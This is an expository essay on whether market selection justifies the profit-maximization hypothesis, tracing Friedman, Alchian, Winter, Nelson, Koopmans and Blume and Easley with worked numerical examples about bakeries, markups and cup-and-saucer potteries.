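Many readers have taken Friedman for an instrumentalist, someone who treats theories as tools for making predictions and thinks it makes no sense to ask whether they are true. Hoyningen-Huene calls this the standard reading of the essay. Lawrence Boland defended it in 1979, claiming that every critic of Friedman had been wrong. On this reading, the sentence about firms is a way to predict what they will do, and it leaves open why the predictions succeed.

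Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, offers a realist reading of Friedman's essay, in which theories try to describe real causes. He thinks the essay is an ambiguous mixture, partly because Friedman used "as if" in two ways. In the example of a ball that falls as if it were in a vacuum, gravity is a real cause and only the absence of air is fictional. Friedman also says that leaves are positioned as if they were seeking sunlight, where the supposed cause, the seeking, is itself fictional. Mäki's reading keeps the first use of "as if" and excludes the second.

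He also objects to Friedman's comparison between assuming a vacuum and assuming that firms maximize. Assuming a vacuum means ignoring a minor influence on the ball, so its proper counterpart would be the assumption that motives other than profit have no effect. Maximization is the counterpart of gravity, because it is meant to be the main influence on the firm. This is a good objection, since a false assumption about air may do little harm to a prediction about a cannonball, but the explanation fails if there is no gravity.

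Mäki suggests that economists can restate the hypothesis as a claim about behavior that ends up maximizing profit, whatever the manager was thinking. Selection then provides indirect evidence for it. He adds that a realist would have to develop a theory of the selection process, as Tjalling Koopmans demanded in 1957.

Others have disagreed about whether this is Friedman's view. Mariyani-Squire (2017), in *Critical reflections on a realist interpretation of Friedman's 'Methodology of Positive Economics'*, objects to Mäki's rewriting the essay while interpreting it, and argues that the instrumentalist reading is more natural. Hoover (2009), in *Milton Friedman's stance*, also reads Friedman as a realist about causes, but bases this on Friedman's historical work on money. *Friedman (1953) and the theory of the firm* (2009) quotes a later remark by Friedman that fits the realist reading, that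 a good theory "pulls out the central forces and gets rid of the rest". Hoyningen-Huene thinks the question is misguided, because physicists have made good predictions by treating the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, while knowing that it consists of particles, without committing themselves to realism or instrumentalism.

Mäki says he is rewriting the essay, so his version is poor evidence of what Friedman believed. It is still the more useful version for assessing the selection argument, because it contains a claim about firms that could turn out to be false. Whether such behavior also amounts to having a goal is a separate question.

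### How Friedman's conclusion differs from Alchian's

Friedman wrote cautiously that natural selection "helps to validate" the maximization hypothesis. He went further in the same sentence, saying that, given natural selection, economists can accept the hypothesis largely because they judge that it "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival". Alchian had given a different condition for survival, realized positive profit. In a footnote, Friedman praised Alchian's paper as important and similar in spirit to his own approach, but he did not mention that Alchian had refused to draw a conclusion about maximization.

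Vromen (2011), in *Allusions to Evolution*, thinks that Friedman mainly wanted to restore economists' confidence in the maximization hypothesis. Alchian had warned them against overconfidence in applying it on the basis of selection, but Friedman apparently saw no reason for such caution. Vromen adds that later Chicago economists, including Becker and Gordon Tullock, assumed that Friedman's argument was valid when they wrote about biology. Tullock's 1971 article was called "The Coal Tit as a Careful Shopper". If selection did produce maximizers in general, economists could apply their models to birds as well as firms, though Friedman did not urge biologists to use those models.

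| | Alchian | Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| What a firm needs in order to survive | Realized positive profit | Behavior close to that of a well-informed maximizer |
| What the survivors are like | Profitable so far, through skill or luck, and possibly far from the maximum | Approximately as-if maximizers |
| What an economist can predict after a change | The direction in which the industry will move | The direction, and roughly the new prices and quantities |

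According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory by Armen Alchian*, Alchian suggested that economists stop calling firms profit maximizers. Friedman wanted to keep the profit-maximization hypothesis and add "as if".

The monopolist who earns 32 when she could earn 36 survives on Alchian's account. On Friedman's, she should be losing resources, but she isn't. Friedman's conclusion follows from Alchian's only if firms well short of the maximum either make losses or fall behind fast enough to disappear. The same firms meet Alchian's and Friedman's conditions for survival when competition is as intense as Enke had in mind and some firms already use the best possible method. Where prices leave room for mistakes, a firm can meet Alchian's condition for decades without meeting Friedman's.

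## Winter's question of what persists in a firm for selection to act on

Friedman did not explain why a firm that behaves well this year should still behave well after it has grown. In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), the American economist Sidney Winter answered that firms follow decision rules, and that the effects of selection can accumulate only if those rules last.

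Alchian and Friedman both inspired the essay, which was Winter's doctoral dissertation at Yale. Winter recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that he built simple models of an industry and found that Friedman's conclusion was sensitive to several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) describes the essay as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection would favor maximizers, and notes that it is less well known than Friedman's.

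### Actions and decision rules

An action is what a firm does on one occasion, such as charging a price of 6 this month. A decision rule, such as "add 50% to unit cost", links the firm's circumstances to its actions. A firm may change its price every month while following the same rule. Tokumaru writes in *Innovation and Organization* that Winter's rules cover pricing, investment and research, and traces the idea partly to Penrose's criticism of Alchian. Winter wrote in 1975 that without a causal link between one generation's characteristics and the next's, "there could be no natural selection and no evolution".

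A hypothetical industry shows how much selection depends on firms repeating their actions. Suppose good actions make a firm grow by 10% a period, bad actions make it shrink by 10%, and each kind starts with half of the industry. If every firm always repeats its action, good actions account for 1.1¹⁰/(1.1¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰) of the industry after ten periods, or about 88%. If each firm instead picks its action at random every period, with equal odds, the expected share of good actions stays at 50%. About one firm in a thousand will act well ten times in a row and grow to 2.6 times its original size, but it is as likely as any other firm to act badly in the next period.

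Between these extremes, a firm might keep its action in most periods and only sometimes pick again at random.

| Chance that a firm picks again each period | Share of good actions after ten periods | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 100% |
| 10% | 75% | 79% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Selection is therefore limited in what it can achieve, even when firms' habits are fairly reliable. If firms choose their habits again once every ten periods on average, about a fifth of the industry will still be acting badly however long selection runs.

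A good reply, suggested by Alchian's account, is that behavior can persist in an industry without persisting in any particular firm. Suppose every firm drops its action each period and copies another firm, and that a firm twice as large is twice as likely to be copied. After the first round of growth, good actions have 55% of the industry, so about 55% of the copies will be good. The share then rises to about 88% after ten periods, just as it does when firms never change. Imitation can take the place of heredity here, although no firm has lasting habits. If one copy in ten goes wrong and produces a random action instead, the share is again limited to 79%.

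This reply depends on what imitators can copy. Tokumaru points out that a firm's rule is not visible. Someone who sees a firm do A can't tell whether its rule is "if B happens, do A" or "if C happens, do A". A rival who copies a price of 6 will keep charging 6 when costs rise, but one who has learned the markup rule behind it will raise the price.

Copying a production method is harder still. Winter (2004), in *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm*, first circulated in 1968, compared it to baking a cake. A list of ingredients doesn't tell anyone how to bake, and even a recipe contains steps like "stir until thick", which are easier to teach in person than to write down. In a large firm, many employees hold parts of the know-how, and each responds to signals from the others by doing something he already knows how to do. This probably makes a firm's methods persist, since a manager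 can't replace them just by deciding to, but it also makes them hard for other firms to copy.

### Whether profitable firms expand

Friedman said that a firm close to maximizing profit will acquire the resources to expand. Winter's model assumes that profitable firms reinvest and so do expand, but real owners can spend the money instead. Suppose one shop earns 16% a year on its capital but its owner takes out 12%, so it grows by 4%. A rival earns 9% and reinvests all of it. If they start at the same size, the less profitable shop will have 90% of their combined capital after 47 years.

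Expansion can also fail because the rule doesn't work on a larger scale. An owner who sets prices by chatting to customers may do very well with one shop and badly with twenty.

The natural reply is that firms can grow with other people's money. If an owner doesn't want to expand, investors can fund somebody else who uses the same method. Blume and Easley describe an extreme case where financial markets are complete (investors can trade claims on every possible future event) and all investors have correct expectations. Nobody would then give capital to a firm that doesn't maximize profit, so such firms would never produce anything and the market selection hypothesis would be trivially true. But this moves the problem from managers to investors. Investors with mistaken expectations may fund firms that don't maximize profit, and how long those firms survive depends on how long the investors'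 money lasts.

### New firms with poor rules

Selection removes poor rules, but new firms can keep bringing them back. Tokumaru reports Winter's point that a less viable type of firm can dominate an industry if enough such firms enter.

Suppose ten shops open each year, nine with a poor rule and one with a good rule. Each year, 20% of the shops with the poor rule close, but only 5% of those with the good rule do. The number of shops with the poor rule settles at 45, because nine then close each year and nine open. The number with the good rule settles at 20. So 69% of shops follow the poor rule, even though it makes them four times as likely to close.

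A defender of Friedman can answer that most new firms are small. If each shop with the good rule sells ten times as much as one with the poor rule, shops with the good rule make 82% of sales. That may be enough for predicting the industry's price and output, but it doesn't justify treating the typical firm as a maximizer. Entrants might also copy the established shops, so that fewer of them would start with the poor rule.

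New firms are also one way better rules reach an industry, so a theory of selection can't leave them out. *A Baseline Model of Industry Evolution* (Winter, Kaniovski and Dosi, 1997) later analyzed industries in which firms differ and new ones keep arriving at random.

### Whether any firm tries the best rule

Alchian had already said that selection can only act on methods that somebody has tried. The best rule is less likely to have been tried than the best single action, because it has to give the best action in every situation the firm might meet. Suppose a shop can charge five different prices. If it faces only one situation, one of the five possible rules is best. If it may face ten different situations, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible rules, and perhaps only one is best in all ten. An industry of a few hundred firms is very unlikely to find that rule by chance.

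Firms don't have to find a rule by chance, though. A manager who understands demand can work out a good price in a situation new to her, without a separate habit for each one. This is probably the best reply, but, as with Friedman's billiard player, it means economists can't ignore how managers make decisions.

The set of actions a maximizer chooses from is also unclear. Standard theory divides production methods into those a firm can use and those it can't. In the 1968 paper, Winter argued that firms know methods to different degrees. At one extreme, a manager can order "Follow production plan B-17" and get roughly what she expects. At the other, a company president who has read about advances in very low temperatures asks the research director whether they might lead to cheaper popsicles. Both requests start a chain of events inside the firm, but nobody can predict much about what the second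 will lead to. If the president never asks, it's hard to say whether the company failed to choose the best available method or that method wasn't available.

Hodgson takes a related problem further by asking what maximizing would mean when firms and their surroundings are evolving, and finds no straightforward answer. A bakery that trains its staff this year may earn less now and more later, so whether it is maximizing depends partly on the period considered.

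### Different rules that lead to the same action

Suppose that good rules persist, profitable firms expand and some firms maximize profit. In Tokumaru's account of the 1964 model, firms with positive profits grow by reinvesting them, firms with losses shrink and firms with zero profit stay the same size. Zero profit here means that revenue just covers all costs, including a normal return on capital. When every remaining firm earns zero profit, none grows or shrinks, and the industry is in what Winter called a selection equilibrium. Firms with different rules can all remain, as long as their rules lead to the profit-maximizing action at the equilibrium price.

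Suppose baking q loaves a day costs a bakery 250 + 0.025q², so its lowest average cost is 5 a loaf, at 100 loaves. Some bakeries choose the most profitable output at each price, others always bake 100 loaves, and the rest aim for revenue of exactly 500 a day, so they bake less when the price rises. Their daily profits are as follows.

| Price of a loaf | Maximizes profit | Always bakes 100 | Aims to take in 500 |
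|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −90 | −100 | −141 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 110 | 100 | 76 |

At a price of 5, all the bakeries bake 100 loaves and earn zero profit, so selection has nothing to act on. Friedman's conclusion is true of the bakeries at that price, but it would mislead an economist predicting their output if demand pushed the price up to 6. Output would rise by 20% if all the bakeries maximized profit. With equal numbers of the three types, it would rise by about 1%, because the bakeries that aim for 500 in revenue would cut back almost as much as the maximizers expand.

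The same problem affects markup pricing, which Hall and Hitch had found to be common. If the elasticity of demand is constant at e, the most profitable price is unit cost multiplied by e/(e − 1). With an elasticity of 3, that price is 1.5 times cost, so a fixed markup of 50% maximizes profit. If the elasticity falls to 2, the most profitable price is twice cost, a markup of 100%.

In this illustration, the firm always sells 100 units at a price of 6, whichever the elasticity:

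| Elasticity | Unit cost | Price with a 50% markup | Best price | Profit with a 50% markup | Highest profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 128 | 128 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 200 | 225 |

As long as the elasticity is 3, selection will favor a 50% markup over one of 30% or 80%, and the surviving firms will respond to a rise in costs exactly as maximizers would. An economist could test the maximization hypothesis against every change in wages and material costs for decades without finding an error. If customers then become less sensitive to price, the hypothesis predicts that the price will rise to 8, but the firm will keep charging 6. Its manager, like the town monopolist, will still see a healthy profit.

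Winter complained in 2016 that economists count successes like those decades of correct predictions as evidence for the standard theory even when a rival theory predicts the same thing. He thinks a good theory of the firm should explain when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption. For the firms in the table, the assumption is reasonable when costs change but not when the elasticity of demand changes.

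### How long conditions have to last

When conditions change, rules that used to earn the same profit can start to earn different profits. Tokumaru reports that Winter accepted this. Non-maximizing firms might disappear if conditions changed radically and the new conditions lasted long enough, but Winter thought it quite uncertain that they would. Selection therefore seems to need a change in conditions, so that the rules give different results, followed by enough stability for the worse firms to shrink.

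Selection may still favor maximizers when no price lasts long, if the same prices keep returning. Suppose the price in the bakery example alternates daily between 4 and 6. Over two days, a maximizing bakery earns 20, one that always bakes 100 loaves breaks even, and one that aims to take in 500 loses about 65. As the maximizers expand, they'll tend to push the average price down, and the bakeries with fixed output will start to lose money too.

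So conditions don't have to stay the same for selection to work if they recur often enough, as seasons do and business cycles might. This is a substantial reply to Winter, since selection under recurring conditions favors firms that respond correctly to change. But it only covers changes that an industry has already been through many times, and economists often want to predict the effects of something new, such as a tax that no government has tried.

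Selection can also be very slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, describes models by Carroll and Harrison in which competition among organizations took a very long time to approach a steady state. Weaker strategies with a strong enough early foothold were often never displaced. Learning speeds up a firm's adjustment to current conditions, but the introduction also describes "competency traps", in which a firm has become so good at handling one set of conditions that it does especially badly when they change.

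### Firms that search when results disappoint

*Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (Winter 1971) models firms as satisficers, which look for an option that is good enough and stop when they find one. A firm in the model keeps its decision rule while its results are satisfactory and searches for another when they disappoint. This is more realistic than assuming that a firm never changes its rule or that it picks a new one every month.

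Because of this, good rules tend to persist and bad ones tend to change. Suppose there are four ways to bake a loaf, which cost 4, 5, 6 and 7. A loaf sells for 5.50, so a bakery whose method costs 6 is losing money. It tries methods at random until it stops making a loss, so it is equally likely to end up with the method that costs 4 or the one that costs 5.

But the bakeries with a cost of 4 earn more, so they expand. Suppose this lowers the price to 4.50. Bakeries with a cost of 5 are now losing money and have to search again. Only the best method will satisfy them, and they'll need four tries on average to find it. All the bakeries may end up with the lowest possible cost, although each was only trying to avoid a loss.

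The process can also get stuck at a price of 5 if every bakery has a cost of 5 and is satisfied with breaking even. At least one bakery must keep searching while the others are content, and this is the role of the "innovating remnant" in Winter's title. A bakery that tries a method at random each year has a 76% chance of finding the best one within five years. Its expansion can then put the others under pressure to search.

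Winter proved a theorem connecting his selection model to the standard analysis of a competitive industry. The theorem partly supports Friedman because it shows that an industry can reach a competitive outcome without every firm calculating how to maximize profit. But Winter reached this result by specifying how firms search and when they stop, which Friedman had left open. Winter also discussed Schumpeterian competition, in which firms compete by introducing new products and methods, so the best method can change before the industry has finished adopting it.

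### Routines, search and selection

Winter developed these ideas with Richard Nelson, a colleague at RAND, where Alchian had also worked. Winter and Nelson (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, replaced the maximizing firm with one that has certain capabilities and decision rules, which they called routines. Tokumaru distinguishes three kinds in their work:

- Operating routines govern what a firm does from day to day with the buildings and machines it has.
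- Investment routines govern how much of that capital it has, and so how fast it grows.
- Search routines change the firm's other routines.

Routines provide heredity, search provides variation, and differences in profit determine which routines spread as firms grow or shrink. Winter and Nelson compared routines to genes, but as Tokumaru argues, the theory doesn't need the comparison.

Search routines also partly answer Penrose's objection to treating innovation as a chance mutation. A firm may spend 5% of its sales on research every year and have settled habits about which projects to fund. Its research is then routine, and its people are deliberately looking for profit, but nobody can predict what they'll find.

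Some of Winter and Nelson's models are Markov processes, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the industry's present state, including each firm's size and routines. Suppose the industry never leaves a certain state once it gets there, and has at least a 1% chance each year of getting there from any other state. It will eventually get there with probability one, but it could take a long time. If the chance is exactly 1% a year, there is a 37% chance that the industry still won't be there after a century. So even if selection is proved to produce the orthodox result eventually, most real industries could still be far from it.

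Blume and Easley describe the version that does reach the orthodox result. Prices are fixed and all firms have access to the same technology, so one type of firm is the most profitable throughout. Because firms invest their retained earnings, this type grows fastest and eventually dominates. The industry then behaves as if its firms maximized profit.

The other conditions correspond to Winter's objections. Successful firms have to keep their routines as they grow, some firm has to start with the best routine or be able to find it, and new firms with poor routines must not arrive faster than selection removes them. Even then, the result covers only the market conditions in which selection took place. Firms with a 50% markup could come to dominate an industry where the elasticity of demand is 3, but the model gives no reason to expect them to double their markup if the elasticity fell to 2.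 Winter and Nelson also recognized that the ranking of rules by profit may itself change with market conditions, a possibility that fixed prices rule out.

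## Koopmans's objection and what happens when prices respond

Winter and Nelson showed that the most profitable type of firm takes over an industry if prices stay fixed. But when some firms grow and others shrink, the industry's output changes, and so do prices. A firm that was profitable before the change may not be profitable after it.

In 1957 the economist Tjalling Koopmans had raised a more general objection, which Blume and Easley (2002) quote in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. He wrote that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximization, economists should "postulate that basis itself" rather than maximization, which selection implies only "in certain circumstances". They should start with firms that grow when they make money and shrink when they lose it, and work out what follows.

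Koopmans's objection matters because a theory of the selection process and a theory of its end state can make different predictions. Suppose every bakery can make a loaf for 5, and a rise in demand pushes the price to 6. The standard theory predicts that bakeries will expand until the price is back at 5. A theory of the process also has to explain how they pay for the expansion. If the industry needs 50% more ovens, and bakeries' profits can pay for at most 20% more each year, the expansion will take more than two years. An economist who assumed the end state would be wrong about bread prices throughout that time, and if the process never reaches the end state, she would always be wrong. Friedman judges a theory by its predictions, so by his own test these errors count against her theory.

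### Removal and equilibrium

Blume and Easley split the market selection hypothesis into two claims. The removal claim is that firms disappear if they don't maximize profit. The equilibrium claim is that the market then looks like a competitive equilibrium in the long run, with price-taking firms maximizing profit, consumers maximizing utility and all markets clearing.

The equilibrium claim does not follow from the removal claim, because an equilibrium also needs every firm to be the right size. If firms that make cups own nearly all the capital in the pottery trade, there will be too few saucers, however well each firm is run. Friedman argued for the removal claim, but economists who use supply-and-demand models also need the equilibrium claim. Enke had made that claim when he said economists could predict industry totals as if every firm maximized profit.

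To test both claims, Blume and Easley built a model of a whole economy in which prices respond to output. Workers supply the inputs, and each capitalist owns one firm. Production takes one period, and a firm must buy its inputs in advance with retained earnings, the money it kept from earlier sales. Nobody can borrow, and a capitalist can save only by reinvesting in her own firm. Everyone forecasts prices correctly.

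The assumption of no outside finance is extreme, but retained earnings matter a great deal in practice. Beker (2007), in *Retained Earnings Dynamic, Internal Promotions and Walrasian Equilibrium*, quotes a comparison of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, which found that retained earnings were the most important source of funds in every country except Japan.

The model also assumes constant returns to scale, so a firm that doubles its inputs can double its output. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, point out that the selection argument needs an assumption like this even without considering random earnings and bankruptcy. If the best bakery's cost per loaf rose as it grew, it might stop growing while worse bakeries still had customers. The argument would also work if there were an unlimited supply of equally good bakeries.

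### When maximizers drive out other firms

A maximizer in this model chooses the most profitable plan it can afford with its retained earnings. Whether it drives out another firm depends on both firms' returns and on how patient their owners are. An owner's discount factor, β, measures her patience as the weight she gives to consumption next period relative to consumption now, so an owner with a β of 0.98 is more patient than one with a β of 0.90.

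Let R be a firm's gross return on an extra unit of investment, so that a return of 16% is 1.16. For owners h and k, calculate this ratio in every period:

β(k)R(k) / β(h)R(h)

Blume and Easley prove that if the running product of the ratios shrinks toward zero, so does k's share of all retained earnings. Apart from patience, the owners' tastes don't affect the result.

If the owners are equally patient, a maximizer drives out a non-maximizer under two conditions:

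- The maximizer's return is never lower, whatever amount the firms invest.
- The maximizer's return is higher by at least some fixed percentage in infinitely many periods.

Blume and Easley also have to assume that the non-maximizer doesn't get better returns the more it invests.

These conditions don't determine how long removal takes. Winter had shown that a maximizer and a firm with a fixed markup may earn the same profit until customers become less sensitive to price. Suppose customers are less sensitive in one year out of ten, and the maximizer's gross return is 10% higher in those years. The maximizer's share of the two firms' combined capital will approach 100%, but if the firms start at the same size, it will take about 230 years to reach 90%.

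If owners differ in patience, a profit-maximizing firm can lose to a less profitable one whose owner reinvests more. Blume and Easley's formula gives how much higher the maximizer's return must be to make up for this. In their examples, an owner reinvests a share of revenue equal to her discount factor. A less profitable firm with a gross return of 1.09 and a discount factor of 0.98 therefore grows by a factor of 1.068 a year. A maximizer whose owner has a discount factor of 0.90 needs a gross return of about 1.19 to grow as fast.

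Price changes can also protect a badly run firm. If two firms have equally patient owners and each is the only maker of its good, neither can disappear, whatever rules they follow. As one shrinks, its product becomes scarce and the price rises until the firm is profitable again.

This supports the removal claim fairly well. For the rest of their analysis, Blume and Easley assume that all owners are equally patient and that every technology has at least one maximizer using it. These assumptions favor Friedman because they ensure that maximizers are in the market from the start.

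### A glut of cups

The equilibrium claim fails in an example with only two firms, even though both maximize profit. Blume and Easley call the goods x and y, but we can think of them as cups and saucers, both made from clay. Each round has one unit of clay. From a unit of clay, firm 1 makes 1 cup and 0.1 saucers, and firm 2 makes 0.001 cups and 1 saucer.

How much prices move depends on how willing people are to have more of one good and less of the other. In the example, a number r measures this. When r is close to 1, people hardly care which good they get. When it is far below zero, they want cups and saucers in nearly fixed proportions. The price of a cup, measured in saucers, is

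(x/y)^(r − 1)

where x and y are the numbers of cups and saucers. With r = −3, a 10% rise in cups relative to saucers lowers this price by about 32%.

Let s be firm 1's share of the two firms' capital. Since they spend all of it on clay, s is also firm 1's share of the clay. Total output is then x = s + 0.001(1 − s) cups and y = 0.1s + (1 − s) saucers. Both owners reinvest the same fraction of their revenue, so firm 1's share of revenue in this round is its share of capital in the next:

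next share = s × (x^(r − 1) + 0.1y^(r − 1)) / (x^r + y^r)

If each firm starts with half of the capital, x is 0.5005 and y is 0.55. With r = −3, firm 1's next share is 0.5 × (15.94 + 1.09) / (7.98 + 6.01), or about 0.61. Repeating the calculation gives the following results.

| Round | Firm 1's share of capital | Cups | Saucers | Price of a cup in saucers | Firm 1's capital is multiplied by | Firm 2's capital is multiplied by |
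|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.46 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 8.2 | 2.17 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.43 | 3.96 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 13.1 | 2.47 | 0.19 |

In the first round cups are slightly scarce. A cup is worth 1.46 saucers, so a unit of clay earns the equivalent of 1.56 saucers in firm 1 and about 1 in firm 2. Firm 1 grows and makes more cups, but people want saucers to go with them, and the price of a cup falls to 0.30 saucers. A unit of clay in firm 1 now earns the equivalent of 0.40 saucers. Firm 2 is now more profitable, though neither firm has changed how it works. Firm 2 then grows and makes too many saucers, which makes firm 1 more profitable again.

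The firms are equally profitable only when a cup costs about 0.90 saucers, which happens when firm 1 has 53% of the capital. This is the economy's only competitive equilibrium. An economist who assumed this equilibrium would predict a constant price of 0.90, but in the first five rounds the price moves between less than 0.01 and more than 13.

An even simpler version shows why the swings grow. If firm 1 made only cups and firm 2 only saucers, the ratio of their capital in each round would be the previous round's ratio raised to the power r. With r = −3, a ratio of 1.1 becomes 0.75, then 2.36, then 0.08. With r = −0.5, it becomes 0.95, then 1.02, then 0.99, approaching 1. The small overlap in what the two firms make reduces the swings a little. In Blume and Easley's version, the equilibrium is stable as long as r is above −1.49.

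Between −1.49 and −2.22, the economy eventually alternates between two states. Below −2.22 it repeats every four rounds, and at sufficiently negative values it never repeats, a pattern called chaos. Blume and Easley found this by running the equation for up to 80,000 rounds. In these cases, the economy does not reach a Pareto optimal outcome, in which nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off.

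The capitalists foresee each glut, but they can't do anything else with their savings. A real pottery could store unsold cups or switch some of its workers to saucers, and either would probably reduce the swings. Blume and Easley doubt that letting firms adapt would rescue the equilibrium claim. They argue that a way of learning that works in stable conditions can fail when conditions change in response to it. That is possible, but their argument comes from other models, and a firm that loses more than half of its capital every second round has strong reasons to try something different.

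### How inefficient firms can win

With two firms, the economy makes the wrong mix of goods but doesn't waste clay, since nobody could get more of both goods from the same amount. Blume and Easley's next example has four firms, two of which are wasteful. Firm 3 makes 0.9 cups and 0.15 saucers from a unit of clay. If 89% of that unit went to firm 1 and 11% to firm 2, together they would make the same number of cups and about 0.19 saucers. Firms 1 and 2 can improve on firm 4 in the same way. In the competitive equilibrium, only firms 1 and 2 operate.

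The economy reaches that equilibrium when r is above −1.71. Below this it alternates between two states, and at about −1.78 firm 4 begins to survive. As r falls further, firm 2 disappears at −5.24, firm 3 appears at −6.28, and from −7.64 downward only the two wasteful firms remain.

Their advantage is that they make a more even mix of goods. With r = −8, the price of a cup alternates between about 9.6 and 0.17 saucers, and each firm's capital changes as follows.

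| Firm | Cups and saucers from a unit of clay | Multiplied by, when cups are scarce | Multiplied by, when saucers are scarce | Multiplied by, over both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0.1 | 2.01 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.05 and 1 | 0.31 | 1.81 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.9 and 0.15 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.74 | 1.35 | 1.00 |

Firm 2 loses 69% of its capital in one round and gains 81% in the next. Because growth compounds, it ends the two rounds with almost half of its capital gone, even though its simple average growth factor is higher than firm 4's, 1.06 compared with 1.04. Firm 1 declines much more slowly and takes about a hundred rounds to lose half of its share.

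The wasteful firms in the example need not be maximizers. If firm 4 could use firm 1's method or firm 2's but makes a mixture out of habit, then maximizers have lost to a non-maximizer. This doesn't contradict the theorem about removal, because neither efficient firm earns more than firm 4 in every round. The efficient firms lose because nothing coordinates them. Blume and Easley add that if firms 1 and 2 merged, the merged firm could move clay to whichever good was about to be scarce, and the wasteful firms would disappear.

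New technology can fail for the same reason. Blume and Easley simulated an economy containing only the wasteful firms, with cups and saucers again strong complements, and then let an entrepreneur discover firm 1's method. Even an entrepreneur who started with a third of the economy's capital eventually lost it. Alchian and Winter had worried that nobody might try the best method, but here it failed even when a well-funded entrepreneur tried it. Beker (2004), in *Are inefficient entrepreneurs driven out of the market?*, also found that entrepreneurs with inefficient technologies can drive out efficient ones when people lack the markets to move wealth freely between periods and possible events.

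### Letting investors choose

The obvious remedy is a capital market. An investor who saw a glut of cups coming would invest in saucers instead, and the glut would not happen. Blume and Easley add markets for loans and for investment in any firm, and prove that if all investors forecast correctly, every outcome is a competitive equilibrium. But such investors never fund non-maximizing firms, so there are none for selection to remove. If some investors make mistakes, the claim that markets remove non-maximizing firms depends on whether markets also remove those investors.

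Mistaken investors can survive. In another version of the pottery example, a third pottery makes only 0.8 times as much as firm 2 from the same clay. A mistaken investor always puts 87.5% of his money into firm 1 and the rest into this wasteful pottery. A second investor always forecasts the equilibrium prices, which would be correct if everyone else did the same. If she starts with more than about 99.94% of all wealth, she ends up with all of it. If she starts with less, her share ends up fluctuating between about 38% and 71%, and the wasteful pottery stays in business permanently.

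The mistaken investor survives because the other investor makes a mistake too. At the prices she expects, firms 1 and 2 are equally good investments, so she can't use her forecast to decide how to divide her money between them. While her share is between 38% and 71%, she puts less than a third of it into firm 1. That leaves cups scarce, and the mistaken investor's large investment in cups earns enough to pay for what he wastes.

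This result depends on the particular rule Blume and Easley chose for how she divides her money. They say that other rules of the same general form lead to the equilibrium from any starting point. The example therefore proves that mistaken investors can survive, but doesn't show how often they do.

A more capable investor would forecast correctly even when other people are wrong. With the preferences used in these examples, she gradually takes over from anyone who funds non-maximizing firms. Blume and Easley think this requires her to know too much. If another investor moves all his money from one firm to another every thirteenth period, she would have to know this in advance and move just enough of her own money to cancel it out. They argue that assuming such an investor begs the question, because it leaves unexplained how anyone came to be so well informed.

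Selection among investors works better when they can bet on every possible event. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One investor knows this and another thinks the coin is fair, but they are otherwise alike. If each places the bets that seem best, the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's rises by 20% after heads and falls by 20% after tails. Because heads is more common, if the first investor starts with half of the wealth, they typically have 90% of it after about 110 tosses.

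Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove a general version of this. In such complete markets, investors' survival depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. The result can fail when markets are incomplete. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, overoptimistic investors push up the price of an asset so far that well-informed investors prefer to spend their money now. This choice is sensible, but they save less as a result and eventually disappear. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) still lists complete markets among the most important qualifications to the selection argument, along with the requirement that rational traders can eventually reach correct beliefs.

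### How much of Friedman's argument survives

Blume and Easley conclude that the market selection hypothesis does not justify the standard equilibrium analysis. In an earlier version of the paper, from 1997, they write that Koopmans's criticism of Friedman "is correct". They show that the equilibrium claim doesn't follow from the removal claim, but their examples don't show that the equilibrium claim usually fails.

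They also prove two theorems that help Friedman. If the economy comes to rest with at least one firm operating each technology, the outcome is competitive. A firm earning more than the others would still be growing, so at rest all operating firms must earn the same return. An economy can also be at rest because the owner of a good technology has no capital and so can never start. But if the economy returns to the same state after any small disturbance, including one that gives this owner a little capital, the outcome is again competitive.

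Friedman can therefore keep the equilibrium claim wherever the market settles down. In the two-firm example, the market fails to settle only if r is below −1.49, which means an elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), of less than about 0.40. If the relative price of cups then rose by 1%, people would reduce the ratio of cups to saucers by less than about 0.4%. In the four-firm example, the elasticity must be below about 0.12 for only the wasteful firms to survive.

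Few rival firms face customers like that. People who find one bakery's bread too expensive buy another's, so a bakery that expands lowers the price of bread for all bakeries without reversing their ranking by cost. The instability is more plausible between industries whose products people use together, particularly if production is slow and the goods are hard to store. The exact thresholds come from invented technologies, so they don't show where a real market would become unstable.

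Koopmans's advice still applies in the favorable cases. An economist who wants to rely on selection has to ask how firms pay for growth, how patient their owners are and how strongly prices respond to output. If the answers are favorable, she can use the equilibrium model with more confidence than Friedman's argument alone justifies.

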